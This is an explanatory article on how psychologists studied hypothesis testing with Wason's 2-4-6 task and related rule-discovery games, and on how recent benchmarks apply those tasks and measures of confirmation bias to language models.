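# Measuring how AI systems test hypotheses and design experiments, using methods from the psychology of scientific discovery

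## How psychologists studied scientific discovery, and why AI is now given the same tasks

The psychology of scientific discovery is the study of how people think up explanations, test them and give them up. Real discoveries are rare and slow, so psychologists often give participants small problems with a hidden answer to find by running tests. AI researchers now give the same problems to language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to learn how well they investigate something they do not already know. The best-known problem dates from 1960 and needs only an experimenter, pencil and paper.

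### The 2-4-6 task

The participant had a record sheet with the numbers 2, 4, 6 at the top. The experimenter explained that these numbers fitted a simple rule about how three numbers relate to one another, and that the participant's job was to find the rule. The participant wrote down another three numbers (a triple) and a reason for choosing them, and the experimenter said whether they fitted the rule. This continued until the participant felt highly confident and announced a rule. If it was wrong, the experimenter said so and the participant carried on. The session ended when the participant announced the right rule, gave up or had spent 45 minutes on the task.

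Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, ran this procedure with 29 psychology undergraduates and printed some of their records. One first-year student, aged 19, began with 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, and was told each time that the numbers fit the rule. She announced that each number is two more than the one before, which was wrong. After 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 also fit, she announced that the middle number is the average of the other two, which was wrong too. She then tried 3-10-17 and 0-3-6, which both fit, and announced that the gap between neighbouring numbers is always the same, nearly the same rule as the one just rejected. Her next try, 12-8-4, was the only one that didn't fit, and she followed it with a fourth wrong announcement. After trying 1-4-9, she gave the correct rule, any three numbers in order of magnitude, 17 minutes after she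 started.

Wason deliberately chose a very broad hidden rule. Almost any rule that 2-4-6 suggests, such as even numbers going up in twos, is a special case of it. Every triple that fits the special case therefore gets a yes, so a participant who tries only examples of a favourite idea can keep getting yeses indefinitely. A triple that breaks the idea but still gets a yes rules the idea out, as 1-50-99 does for "add two each time". A no can be less useful than it looks, because the participant's idea may also predict it. For example, 6-4-2 gets a no, but someone who believes the numbers must rise by two would expect that.

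Six of the 29 participants announced the right rule on their first attempt. Thirteen made one wrong announcement, nine made two or more, and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the task for language models, reports that 21 had found the rule by the end.

The six participants whose first announcement was correct tried 8 triples on average before making it, against 3.68 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. For each participant, Wason also divided the number of triples that clashed with the participant's written reasons by the number that agreed with them. The average ratio was 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22, and 15 of the 22 tried no clashing triples. In more than half of cases, participants who heard that a rule was wrong next tried another triple that fitted it. Three announced the same rule again in different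 words. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on a slip in the wording.

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults test their beliefs unprompted when a situation does not look scientific. In his view, they collect cases that agree with their beliefs and then stop. He also considered more charitable explanations. The students might have announced a rule because they hoped to leave, or they might have mistaken the task for the familiar kind of number puzzle that has only one right continuation. But neither explanation could account for the nine students who announced wrong rules at least twice, because by then they knew that announcing a rule would not let them leave and that more than one rule was possible.

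These results come from one rule, one rather misleading starting triple and 29 psychology students, but the retrospective *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* counts Wason's paper among the most cited in its journal's history. Later writers regularly call the result "confirmation bias", the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes, though the paper does not use the phrase. According to the handbook chapter *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning* (Dunbar and Klahr, 2012), Wason concluded that people try to confirm their hypotheses when they ought to try to disconfirm them. Researchers disagree about whether the students' behaviour deserves that description, because testing cases that fit one's hypothesis is sometimes the best thing to do.

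### Games, simulated worlds and working laboratories

Wason's 2-4-6 task belongs to a slightly older family of rule-discovery games. In 1956 Jerome Bruner and colleagues laid out 81 cards that differed in the shape, colour and number of their figures and in their borders. Participants picked one card at a time, were told whether it was an example of a hidden concept, and tried to work out the concept. Wason's task had no cards, so participants had to invent their own tests, with nothing in front of them to remind them of possibilities they had overlooked.

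Other psychologists wanted something closer to an experiment, so they built small simulated worlds in which participants try to work out how a system behaves by intervening in it, and the system may behave unexpectedly. Kevin Dunbar and Jonathan Fugelsang built a simulation in which only some outcomes matched students' theories, and found that students spent much longer on the outcomes that did not match. Work of this kind also led David Klahr and Dunbar to describe discovery as a search through two spaces at once, one of possible hypotheses and one of possible experiments.

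The remaining approach was to study scientists outside the psychology laboratory. Dunbar, in *How scientists think*, argued for watching scientists work on significant problems of their own. In 1991 and 1992, Dunbar spent a year with three molecular biology laboratories and one immunology laboratory, using their weekly meetings as data. This method is more realistic than psychology experiments but less controlled, since nobody, including the psychologist, knows the right answer.

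Machines have been part of this field almost from the start, and giving the psychologists' tasks to language models is a recent continuation of that work. DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules by generating candidates and eliminating those that did not match measurements. Herbert Simon, an early theorist of problem solving, and his colleagues wrote programs that retraced historical discoveries, one of them based on the diaries of the biochemist Hans Krebs. *Children, Adults, and Machines as Discovery Systems* (Klahr, 1994) set out a common framework for the psychological studies and for machine learning.

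### The operations that make up discovery

Simon, Pat Langley and Gary Bradshaw wrote in 1981 that there is "no unitary activity" called scientific discovery, and listed about nine activities instead, from designing experiments to inventing instruments. Later authors divided the process into fewer parts. Klahr and Li (2005) use three phases: generating hypotheses, designing experiments and evaluating evidence. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of work on language models, uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division, in which an inquirer forms a hypothesis, derives predictions from it and checks them against what happens. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) uses finer labels, marking each step of an AI system's written record as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update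 or a commitment.

These schemes differ mainly in where they draw the lines. Five operations cover most of what they have in common, and Wason's students performed all five:

- Forming a hypothesis. The student who started with 8-10-12 could not announce "any rising numbers" until the idea had occurred to her, however good her tests were.
- Choosing a test, which in Wason's task means writing down a triple.
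- Reading the result, which means working out how the answer bears on the hypothesis. A yes to 1-50-99 rules out "add two each time", and a no to 6-4-2 leaves it standing.
- Revising the hypothesis. The three students who restated an old rule in new words failed at this, although they had just heard that the rule was wrong.
- Committing, which means deciding that the evidence is enough and announcing an answer. Students who did so after three or four triples mostly committed too early.

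Separating these operations is useful because a person or a machine can be good at one and poor at another, and the remedy depends on which one is weak. The separation is also somewhat artificial, because a student with a poor stock of hypotheses will choose poor tests, having no rival idea to test against. Each task also makes some operations easier than they are in real research. In Wason's task, for example, the experimenter always answered immediately and truthfully, so participants needed only a little logic to interpret the result and did not have to judge whether equipment was faulty.

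### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, up high until someone grinds it, and dry until it drowns. The answer is a coffee bean. A model without the extra reasoning immediately answered that it was a sugar cube and explained how each line could fit. A reasoning model listed pencil, coffee beans and candle as candidates, compared them with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. The text it wrote is a short record of weighing hypotheses, which is part of why psychologists' tasks suit reasoning models.

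Neither kind of model can run an experiment just by answering a question. To do that, it has to work as an agent, which is a language model run in a loop where it acts, sees the result and acts again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent because it lets the system try one approach, see it fail and switch to another. The program around the model is called the scaffold. It prompts the model, passes on its tool requests, adds each result to the record and repeats until a stopping condition is met. (Some engineers reserve the word "harness" for the part that turns the model's text into actions.) In an AI version of the 2-4-6 task, the model writes a triple, a short program checks it against the hidden rule, and the scaffold adds the yes or no to the transcript, which serves the same purpose as Wason's sheet of paper. Both the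 model and the scaffold can affect performance, so a careful study varies both.

### Problems inside and outside the training data

The people in Wason's experiment had presumably never seen the 2-4-6 task before, but a language model almost certainly has. *The 2-4-6 Task*, a public teaching page from Oxford University Press, gives the solution (each digit is larger than the one before it) and explains the usual mistake. A model that answers "ascending numbers" may just be recalling a page like this one. Researchers call it data contamination when test questions or their answers appear in the training text and inflate the score.

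The opposite case is an out-of-distribution problem, one unlike anything in the data a model was trained on. For example, a program might invent substances after the model's training has ended, give them made-up names and properties, and randomly choose the laws by which they affect one another. No text states those laws, so the model can learn them only by experiment.

Even so, the model would recognise a good deal. The instructions are in English, the laws probably involve arithmetic, and mixing two things to see what happens is a familiar idea. Out-of-distribution is a matter of degree, and nobody can say exactly where a problem falls for a model trained on a large part of the internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this difficulty by training a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that contain essentially no typing errors, and then adding errors. The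 errors are certain to be new to the model, but it is only a toy model. Many of the AI tasks are neither wholly new nor wholly familiar. Jhaveri and colleagues, for example, start some of their games from 79-43-31, with a hidden rule such as "non-increasing". A model is unlikely to have read the answer to that game, but it has read about many games like it.

### Known answers and visible steps

Existing science tests for AI, as Ríos-García and colleagues describe them, measure whether a system answers questions in a field, carries out a data analysis, reproduces a published result or writes a paper that passes peer review. The scores show whether the system succeeded, but not how. According to He and Chen, most tests of reasoning in language models are deductive, meaning that the model receives the premises and derives what follows. Forming a hypothesis and revising it in light of evidence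 get much less attention. Researchers who evaluate AI-generated research ideas tend to rate them for novelty or creativity, and those ratings depend heavily on the rater.

A hidden-rule task avoids both difficulties. The experimenter made the rule, so it is clear whether an answer is right, and every test is recorded. In Wason's study, 21 of 29 students eventually found the rule, but only 6 were right the first time they announced one. Only the record of their tests shows that most of those who failed at first had never tried a triple that could have proved them wrong.

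Wason also found that the reasons students gave for their triples could be an unreliable record of what they had done. Some students believed they had changed their rule when they had only reworded it. A model's written reasoning may be unreliable in the same way, which is a reason to give more weight to the tests a model chooses than to its commentary on them.

Simon and colleagues argued that scientists at the edge of knowledge resemble novices more than experts. Their expertise covers what is already known, and beyond it they fall back on trial and error. If so, a puzzle about three numbers, which requires no expertise, may capture something that matters at the point of discovery. Dunbar's year in the laboratories reflects the opposite suspicion, that the puzzle leaves out too much of real science.

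The answer matters most to people who want to know whether AI can do research alone, because no one can tell a researcher whether a hypothesis is correct. Wason remarked that in real life no authority can rule on an inference, and that it can only be checked against the evidence. In his experiment, 15 of the 21 students who found the rule did so only after the experimenter had told them at least once that they were wrong. Without that help, they would have left believing a false rule, with a series of "yes" answers to support it.

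AI safety research, which studies whether AI systems behave as people intend and how to make them do so, is one of the fields that people consider handing to AI. Suppose an agent has to establish whether another model reports its own mistakes honestly. It tries a dozen situations in which it expects honesty, finds it in all of them, and concludes that the model is honest. The agent may be right, but it has the same kind of evidence as the student had after 8-10-12, 14-16-18 and 20-22-24. People relying on its report would need to know whether it had also tried a test like 1-50-99.

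## When looking for confirmation is a mistake

Trying a case that fits a hypothesis can show that the hypothesis is wrong. If someone believes that any rising triple fits the hidden rule, tries 3-7-8 and gets a no, that answer refutes the belief. Wason's students kept getting yeses because the hidden rule was broader than their hypotheses. Whether they tested badly depends partly on what they could have known about the rule.

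Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, worked out when tests of a hypothesis can succeed. They call a test positive if the case fits the person's current hypothesis and negative if it does not. For someone who believes the rule is "increasing by two", 6-8-10 is a positive test and 2-4-7 is a negative one. In many experiments, people run mostly positive tests, which Klayman and Ha call the positive test strategy. They distinguish this from confirmation bias because a positive test can be the one most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong.

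### Five relations between hypothesis and rule

Let H be the current hypothesis and R the hidden rule. A result contradicts H if a case that fits H gets a no, or a case that does not fit H gets a yes. Either result is a conclusive falsification, meaning that H is wrong as it stands. Any other result is ambiguous, because it could occur whether H is right or wrong.

The overlap between the cases covered by H and R determines which contradictions are possible. In a small version of Wason's task that uses only the whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 ordered triples, of which 120 are strictly increasing and 6 increase by two (1-3-5 up to 6-8-10). In the table, H is always "increasing by two", while R changes.

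| Relation | Example of R | Positive tests that falsify H | Negative tests that falsify H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and R identical | increasing by two | 0 of 6 | 0 of 994 |
| H inside R (too narrow) | increasing | 0 of 6 | 114 of 994 |
| H contains R (too broad) | consecutive even numbers, rising | 3 of 6 | 0 of 994 |
| Partial overlap | three even numbers | 3 of 6 | 122 of 994 |
| Disjoint | decreasing | 6 of 6 | 120 of 994 |

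When H is identical to R, nothing can falsify it, but no single test can prove it either. Certainty would require trying every triple.

When the hypothesis H lies inside the true rule R, positive tests cannot reveal the error. In Wason's original task, H is "increasing by two" and R is "increasing", and a random negative test falsifies H 114 times in 994, or 11.5% of the time. If the two rules are swapped, a random positive test falsifies H 114 times in 120, or 95% of the time, and a negative test never does.

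When the hypothesis and R partly overlap, both kinds of test can work. The two should rarely be disjoint in this game, because the experimenter starts by giving an example that fits R, and any hypothesis that also fits the example shares at least that case with R.

Outside the laboratory, people usually can't tell which relation holds. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If any visual advertising would work, running more television commercials will never reveal the mistake, but if only prime-time commercials work, no other test can reveal it.

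The advice to "seek disconfirmation" therefore has two meanings, which Klayman and Ha think earlier writers had confused. One is to run negative tests, which check cases where the hypothesis predicts a "no". The other is to test cases that are likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper, whose work lay behind much of this research, recommended the second, but psychologists mostly counted how often people did the first. Sometimes only the second is possible. Someone checking the claim that an AI model is honest in every situation has no negative test to run, because the claim covers every situation, but they can still test the situations where honesty is most likely to fail.

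### Rare properties and hypotheses of the right size

A person who does not know how H and R are related can still make a reasonable guess about which test to run. The guess depends on two proportions: *t*, the share of all cases that fit the hidden rule, and *h*, the share that fit the hypothesis. If *z*⁺ is the chance that a random positive test falsifies the hypothesis, and *z*⁻ the chance that a random negative test does, Klayman and Ha's equation is:

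*z*⁺ = 1 − *t*/*h* + *z*⁻ × (1 − *h*)/*h*

If the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the rule, *t*/*h* is 1 and the first two terms cancel. Then *z*⁺ equals *z*⁻ multiplied by (1 − *t*)/*t*, and that factor is more than 1 whenever the rule covers fewer than half of all cases.

If H and R are the same size, H wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. The wrong inclusions are among the few cases that H covers, where a positive test easily finds them, while the omissions are scattered among the many cases that H doesn't cover. For example, suppose H is "three even numbers" and R is "three numbers from 2 to 6". Each covers 125 of the 1,000 triples, and they share 27. H therefore has 98 wrong inclusions among the 125 triples it covers and 98 omissions among the other 875. A positive test falsifies H 78% of the time, and a negative test does so 11% of the time.

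Klayman and Ha argue that both conditions are common in real inquiry. Most things people want to predict are rare (schizophrenia affects less than 1% of people), and few people take seriously a hypothesis they think predicts far too many or far too few cases. Looking for a disease in people who seem not to be at risk is a slow way to find out that a list of risk factors is wrong.

Positive testing fails in Wason's task because the condition about size is not met. "Increasing by two" covers only a twentieth as many triples as the true rule, "increasing". The failure isn't due to the true rule being common, since it covers only 12% of the triples in the small version and about a sixth when the range of numbers is large. Students who had seen one example had no way to know that their guess was too narrow, so their first few positive tests look quite defensible. Their behaviour after a rejected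 announcement is harder to defend. A student who has heard yes to every example of a rule, and then hears that the rule is wrong, has good reason to suspect that it is too narrow. Yet Wason's students often tested another triple that fitted the rejected rule.

Klayman and Ha add that the choice of test also depends on which mistakes are worse. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people learns most by checking on those who seemed competent, which is a positive test. A doctor who fears missing an infectious disease should recheck people who tested negative. Sometimes only one kind of test is practical. A university can see how its admitted students do, but to learn whether it was wrong about the students it expected to fail, it would have to admit them.

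The other complication is noise, which arises when feedback contains errors or no rule predicts perfectly. A single contradiction is then no longer conclusive, so Klayman and Ha measure a test by its expected effect on belief in the hypothesis. For a positive test, this effect is proportional to *z*⁺ minus the error rate that even the best possible rule would have. The best test is the one whose expected error rate is furthest above this minimum. If both kinds of test have the same minimum, the earlier advice still applies.

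### Choosing a card when the property is rare

Another of Wason's tasks led to a bolder defence of people's choices. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the logically correct choice is to turn over A and 7. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) cites results in which 4% of participants chose those two cards and 46% chose A and 2.

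Klayman and Ha think people who choose the 2 are misapplying the positive test strategy, since nothing on the back of that card can break the rule. Oaksford and Chater reply that people may be deciding whether the rule holds or letters and numbers are unrelated, and that turning over the 2 can help them decide. They calculate how much each card should reduce a person's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

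Oaksford and Chater's everyday example is the claim that eating tripe makes people sick. Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 eat tripe and that a tenth of the others feel sick anyway. If tripe always causes sickness, 100 tripe eaters and 90 others feel sick, so 53% of sick people have eaten it. If tripe has no effect, only 10% of sick people have. Asking a sick person whether they ate tripe is therefore quite informative. Among people who feel well, none have eaten tripe if it always causes sickness, and 10% have if it has no effect, so the answer will nearly always be "no" under either hypothesis. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the sick person's answer is about three times as informative as the well person's on their measure.

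The advantage of asking a sick person depends on tripe eating and sickness both being rare, which Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption. If half of all people ate tripe and half of the others felt sick anyway, the chance that a sick person had eaten tripe would be 67% if tripe always caused sickness and 50% if it had no effect. For a well person, the chances would be 0% and 50%, so the well person would be the better one to ask.

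Jonathan Evans and David Over objected that Oaksford and Chater's model of the selection task was wrong as an account of what people ought to do and could not fit some existing data. Donald Laming argued that a correct probabilistic analysis agrees with logic. In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater replied that an equivalent measure meets the first objection and that a modified model fits the data. They also rejected Laming's analysis. The later review *Optimal data selection* concludes that some version of the model is still the best account of the task.

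The model's good fit doesn't show whether people's choices are rational. Oaksford and Chater say that depends on whether the model describes people's environment correctly. Eating tripe and getting sick are plausibly rare, but about half of all whole numbers are even. For the model to explain choices about even numbers, participants would have to be applying a habit from ordinary life to a task it doesn't suit.

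### Many possible rules and few in mind

Klayman and Ha's calculation covers one hypothesis at a time. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, ask which tests find the right rule fastest when there are many candidates. Someone who could list all the candidates should test a case that fits half of them. With 32 equally likely rules, this leaves 16 whatever the answer, and there is no reason to favour positive tests of any particular rule.

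People usually have only a few candidate rules in mind, which limits how much positive testing helps. Suppose that each of the 32 rules covers a tenth of all cases. A random case fits about 3 of them, so the answer is usually no, which eliminates only those 3. A case chosen to fit the one rule a person has in mind fits about 4, and a case chosen to fit four rules at once fits about 7. Positive testing therefore brings the number closer to the ideal of 16, but the improvement is small when the person has only one rule in mind.

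This argument works only if the rules are sparse, meaning that on average they cover less than half of the possible cases. Navarro and Perfors expect this because a good category groups things that resemble one another more than they resemble anything outside it, and members of a large group are rarely as alike as members of a small one can be. They checked this on all 32,768 groups that can be formed from 15 kinship terms. The groups that met this standard even slightly contained about half of the terms on average, but only smaller groups met a stricter one.

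The argument also relies on the assumptions that the rules in a person's mind are a random sample of the plausible ones and that they are independent of one another. Neither assumption holds in Wason's task, where 2-4-6 brings to mind narrow rules, many of which lie inside broader ones. Navarro and Perfors accept that the strategy fails there. They also expect its advantage to shrink as people eliminate candidates or keep more of them in mind, which fits earlier evidence that starting with confirming tests and then moving to disconfirming ones works better. Memory limits may do less to justify the strategy for a language model, which can write out dozens of candidate rules and consult the list before each test.

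In *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (2011), Joseph Austerweil and Thomas Griffiths prove a stronger result for a narrower case, in which each hypothesis predicts exactly one next event in a sequence. After 2 and 4, for example, "add two" predicts 6 and "double" predicts 8. Suppose a person gives 6 a 60% chance, 8 a 30% chance and 10 the remaining 10%. Asking "is it 6?" has a 40% chance of refuting "add two". Asking "is it 8?" refutes it only if the answer is yes, which has a 30% chance. No question about another number can be more likely to refute "add two" than asking about 6, because no single alternative to 6 can be more likely than all the alternatives combined.

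The proof covers both the chance of falsifying the current hypothesis and the expected gain in information. It assumes that people predict the next event as probability theory requires and that they test the hypothesis they think most likely. Four experiments supported these assumptions. But the proof does not apply to the 2-4-6 task, because a rule like "increasing" allows many different triples.

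### Three measures of biased testing

Researchers can score a person or a model on this behaviour with three measures. The oldest is Wason's ratio of negative to positive tests, in which a low number suggests bias. Wason averaged the ratios of individual players. Jhaveri and colleagues, who use the measure for language models, pool the tests from all games and divide the total number of negative tests by the total number of positive ones. The two methods can give quite different results. If one player runs four negative tests and one positive, and another runs no negative tests and five positive, the average of their ratios is 2 but the pooled ratio is 0.67.

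The second measure is the share of tests that are positive. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) labels this share "Confirmation bias" and uses it in a version of Wason's game built from word categories, where the hidden rule might be "animals" and the opening example might be three vertebrates. For a single player, this share and Wason's ratio can each be calculated from the other. A ratio of 0.24 means that about 81% of tests were positive.

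Bertolazzi and colleagues report a third measure, the conclusive falsification rate, which is the proportion of tests that contradict the player's current hypothesis. The small version of Wason's task shows how far this rate can differ from the other two measures. Each row below describes a player who keeps one hypothesis and picks tests of one kind at random.

| H | R | Tests | Negative-to-positive ratio | Share positive | Expected falsification rate |
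|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| increasing by two | increasing | all positive | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| increasing by two | increasing | all negative | no finite value | 0% | 11.5% |
| increasing | increasing by two | all positive | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| increasing | increasing by two | all negative | no finite value | 0% | 0% |

The first two measures rank the players correctly when the hypothesis is too narrow, but in reverse when it is too broad. In the second case, a player who will almost certainly discover the mistake on the first try gets the worst possible score for bias, and a player who can never discover it gets the best.

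Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 study in which Ryan Tweney and colleagues gave participants Wason's task but called the triples "DAX" or "MED" instead of right or wrong. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the problem much more often. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of each. If a triple they expected to be MED turned out to be DAX, they could learn that their idea of DAX was too narrow.

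Both measures also depend on knowing which hypothesis a person was testing. Wason's first-year student tried 1-50-99 at about the time she moved from "add two each time" to "the middle number is the average of the other two". The triple is a negative test of the first hypothesis and a positive test of the second. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* presents evidence that some people reason counterfactually in rule discovery, and someone who briefly supposes that a rival hypothesis is true may pick a case that fits it. Wason could rely on the students' written reasons, while Jhaveri and colleagues have a language model translate each stated guess into a short program, which then checks the triple.

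Whether the simpler measures are good enough depends on the game. Bertolazzi and colleagues draw their opening examples from a narrow part of the hidden category so that players will start with hypotheses that are too narrow. For almost all of the 12 models they tested, H lay inside R on more than half of the turns. Among those models, the ones with a higher share of positive tests almost always had a lower conclusive falsification rate (a rank correlation of −0.94). The share of positive tests is therefore a reasonable simple measure in this game, but the correlation is no evidence that it would work in a game with narrow rules.

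Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but keep Wason's ratio because their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are not, however. One of their sets contains both "all prime numbers" and "all positive", and each rule in a set takes a turn as the hidden one. If a model guesses "all positive" when the hidden rule is "all prime numbers", its hypothesis is too broad and only positive tests can correct it, but the ratio counts those tests as signs of bias.

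The conclusive falsification rate avoids this problem, but calculating it requires knowing the hidden rule, so it can't be used for research on an open question. Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini, one of the models they were testing, judge how H and R were related on every turn. It classified some hypotheses as disjoint from R. Since the opening examples always fit R, either the players had proposed hypotheses that contradicted examples they had already seen, or GPT-5-Mini had misclassified the hypotheses.

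Bad hypotheses also raise the rate, because a wild guess is easier to refute than a nearly correct one. Once a player has found the right rule, no test can falsify it, so a careful player who runs five more checks before announcing it gets a lower rate than one who announces it immediately.

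## How language models do on rule-discovery tasks

Researchers began giving language models versions of the 2-4-6 task in late 2024, and the first scores were low. In one pilot experiment, AI safety researchers chose ten rules about lists of whole numbers, such as "no number appears twice". They showed each of 11 models three lists that fitted the rule, then let it test five more lists per round for up to 19 rounds. On average the models found 11% of the rules. Four models found none, and the best, a version of Claude, found four. When the researchers played four games among themselves, they found the rule every time, within 11 turns. The instructions told the models to try to falsify their hypotheses, but they didn't do so consistently, and some added special cases to a refuted rule instead of giving it up. In about a quarter of cases, the models, mostly smaller ones, also failed to answer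 in the required format.

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, October 2024) asks models to find a hidden rule about three numbers, as Wason's task did, but gives them no opening example and only one guess. The model can test up to 30 triples. It then writes the rule as a line of code, which must agree with the hidden rule on more than 74,000 triples. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of the 50 rules (28%).

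Some of the wrong answers look a lot like those of Wason's students. One hidden rule was that the product of the three numbers had to be odd. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered that each number must be 1 or −1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long formula about powers of two and multiples of three, which accepts only the triple 1-1-1. Trying 3-5-7 would have refuted both answers.

Banatt and colleagues also checked whether models were worse at choosing tests or at interpreting them. They gave one model the triples and answers that another had collected, but not its written reasons, and asked for the rule. Using a GPT-4o model's tests, o1-mini found 19 of the 50 rules, five more than any model had found alone. It did worse with its own tests, so its weakness was in choosing them. DeepSeek Chat v2.5 had a more basic problem choosing tests. Its games allowed at most 1,500 tests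 altogether, and 489 times it chose a triple it had already tried.

### What reasoning adds

By 2026, scores were higher and experiments were larger. Jhaveri and colleagues ran 80 games per model, using 16 hidden rules and 20 opening triples. On each of up to 45 turns, the model gives its current guess at the rule and then tests a triple. It receives feedback on whether the triple fits the hidden rule, but never on whether its guess is right. A game counts as solved if another language model judges any of the guesses correct. This standard is generous because the model doesn't have to identify which guess was correct. A researcher checked 200 of the judge's verdicts and found that 198 were right.

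The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family that they ran both with and without reasoning mode, making 11 set-ups. Without help, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model with reasoning off to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o solved nine of its 80 games, all with its opening announcement, before it had tested anything. In the other 71, it never announced the right rule, despite 45 turns of evidence.

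A model that announces a rule before running any test is sometimes right by luck. Each opening triple is used with four different hidden rules, so a model that always makes the same first guess can be right in up to a quarter of its games. The table separates these lucky guesses from the rules that the Qwen3 models found after at least one test.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Rules found, of 80 | Before any test | After testing | Negative tests per positive test |
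|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 17 | 7 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 18 | 14 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 26 | 18 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 33 | 12 | 21 | 0.14 |

With reasoning on, the three models found 48 rules after testing, compared with 16 when it was off. But they ran fewer negative tests, so less biased testing can't explain why reasoning helped. For Qwen3-32B, negative tests fell from a third of the total to about an eighth.

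A likelier explanation is that a model with room to think infers better rules from the same answers. The Qwen3 models wrote more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per turn with reasoning on, but only seven or eight with it off, barely enough to state a rule or a triple. A side experiment suggests that thinking of the rule is much of the difficulty. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the same models, with reasoning on, a list of 12 rules that fitted the opening triple and told them all were equally likely. With only four tests and five announcements, the models found 69% to 79% of the rules. Announcing five of the 12 at random would succeed 42% of the time, so the list made the games much easier, but the models clearly used their tests too.

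Negative testing still seems to matter. Set-ups with a higher ratio of negative to positive tests generally found more rules, and the trend was stronger among models that reason. Within a single model, the pattern is less regular. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 0.85 negative tests per positive test in the games it solved and 0.56 in those it failed, as expected if negative tests help. But for the two smaller Qwen3 models with reasoning on, the ratio was slightly lower in the games they solved. The ratios in the table mostly reflect failed games, because a failed game contributes 45 tests to a model's overall ratio, while a solved game usually contributes around ten.

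### Rules about words

The 2-4-6 task is probably in models' training data, which is one reason Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced numbers with word categories in June 2026. One of their games opens with a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and the hidden rule is "animals". On each of up to 20 turns, the player can test three more items or guess the rule. Unlike in the number games, the player is told when a guess is wrong. Another copy of the same model plays the experimenter.

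Each of 12 models played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat found the most rules (75%), followed by the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B (68%). DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without reasoning, found 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano found only 12%.

In the word games, models that ran a larger share of positive tests usually found fewer rules, with a rank correlation of −0.78. About 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, against 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. In the Qwen3 results, by contrast, reasoning went with fewer negative tests. The Qwen3 comparison is better evidence about what reasoning itself does, because it switches reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas the word games compare models that also differ in size and training.

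The link between testing and success also appears in individual games. Positive tests made up 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it solved and 50% in those it failed. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games, allowing for differences between players and for mistakes by the experimenter. The statistical model predicts that a typical player whose experimenter makes no mistakes will succeed in 88% of games with no positive tests and 10% of games with only positive tests. Mistakes by the experimenter had little effect.

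These figures don't show that positive testing caused the failures. A player might instead fall back on positive tests after running out of ideas, and it has plenty of turns to do so because a failed game can last all 20.

The design of the games also makes a strong correlation likely. Because the opening examples come from a narrow part of the hidden category, the player's first hypothesis is usually narrower than the true rule, and only a negative test can reveal the mistake. The games can show whether a model will test cases outside its own hypothesis when it needs to, which the weaker models often didn't do, but not whether it knows when such tests are needed. A player that ran negative tests out of habit would do well in these games but badly in one where its first guess was too broad.

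A related problem is that only five categories ever serve as the hidden rule: animal, artifact, body part, food and plant. A player that tends to guess very general categories would have an advantage that has little to do with testing. The five were not equally easy, though. GPT-5.2-Chat found "animal" every time, but most models found "artifact" in 30% of games or fewer. That category covers churches, guitars and missiles, so a player that has just seen three kinds of guitar must generalize a long way to reach it. Positive testing was also most common in the artifact games. The players may have failed to come up with a broader category to try, in which case their poor tests resulted partly from poor hypotheses.

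Failed games contained more hypotheses that overlapped with the true category without fitting inside it. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such a hypothesis was 27 percentage points higher in failed games than in solved ones. The models also sometimes proposed rules about spelling rather than meaning, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one spelling rule in 23 of its 25 failed games, and GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, did so in 41 of its 42.

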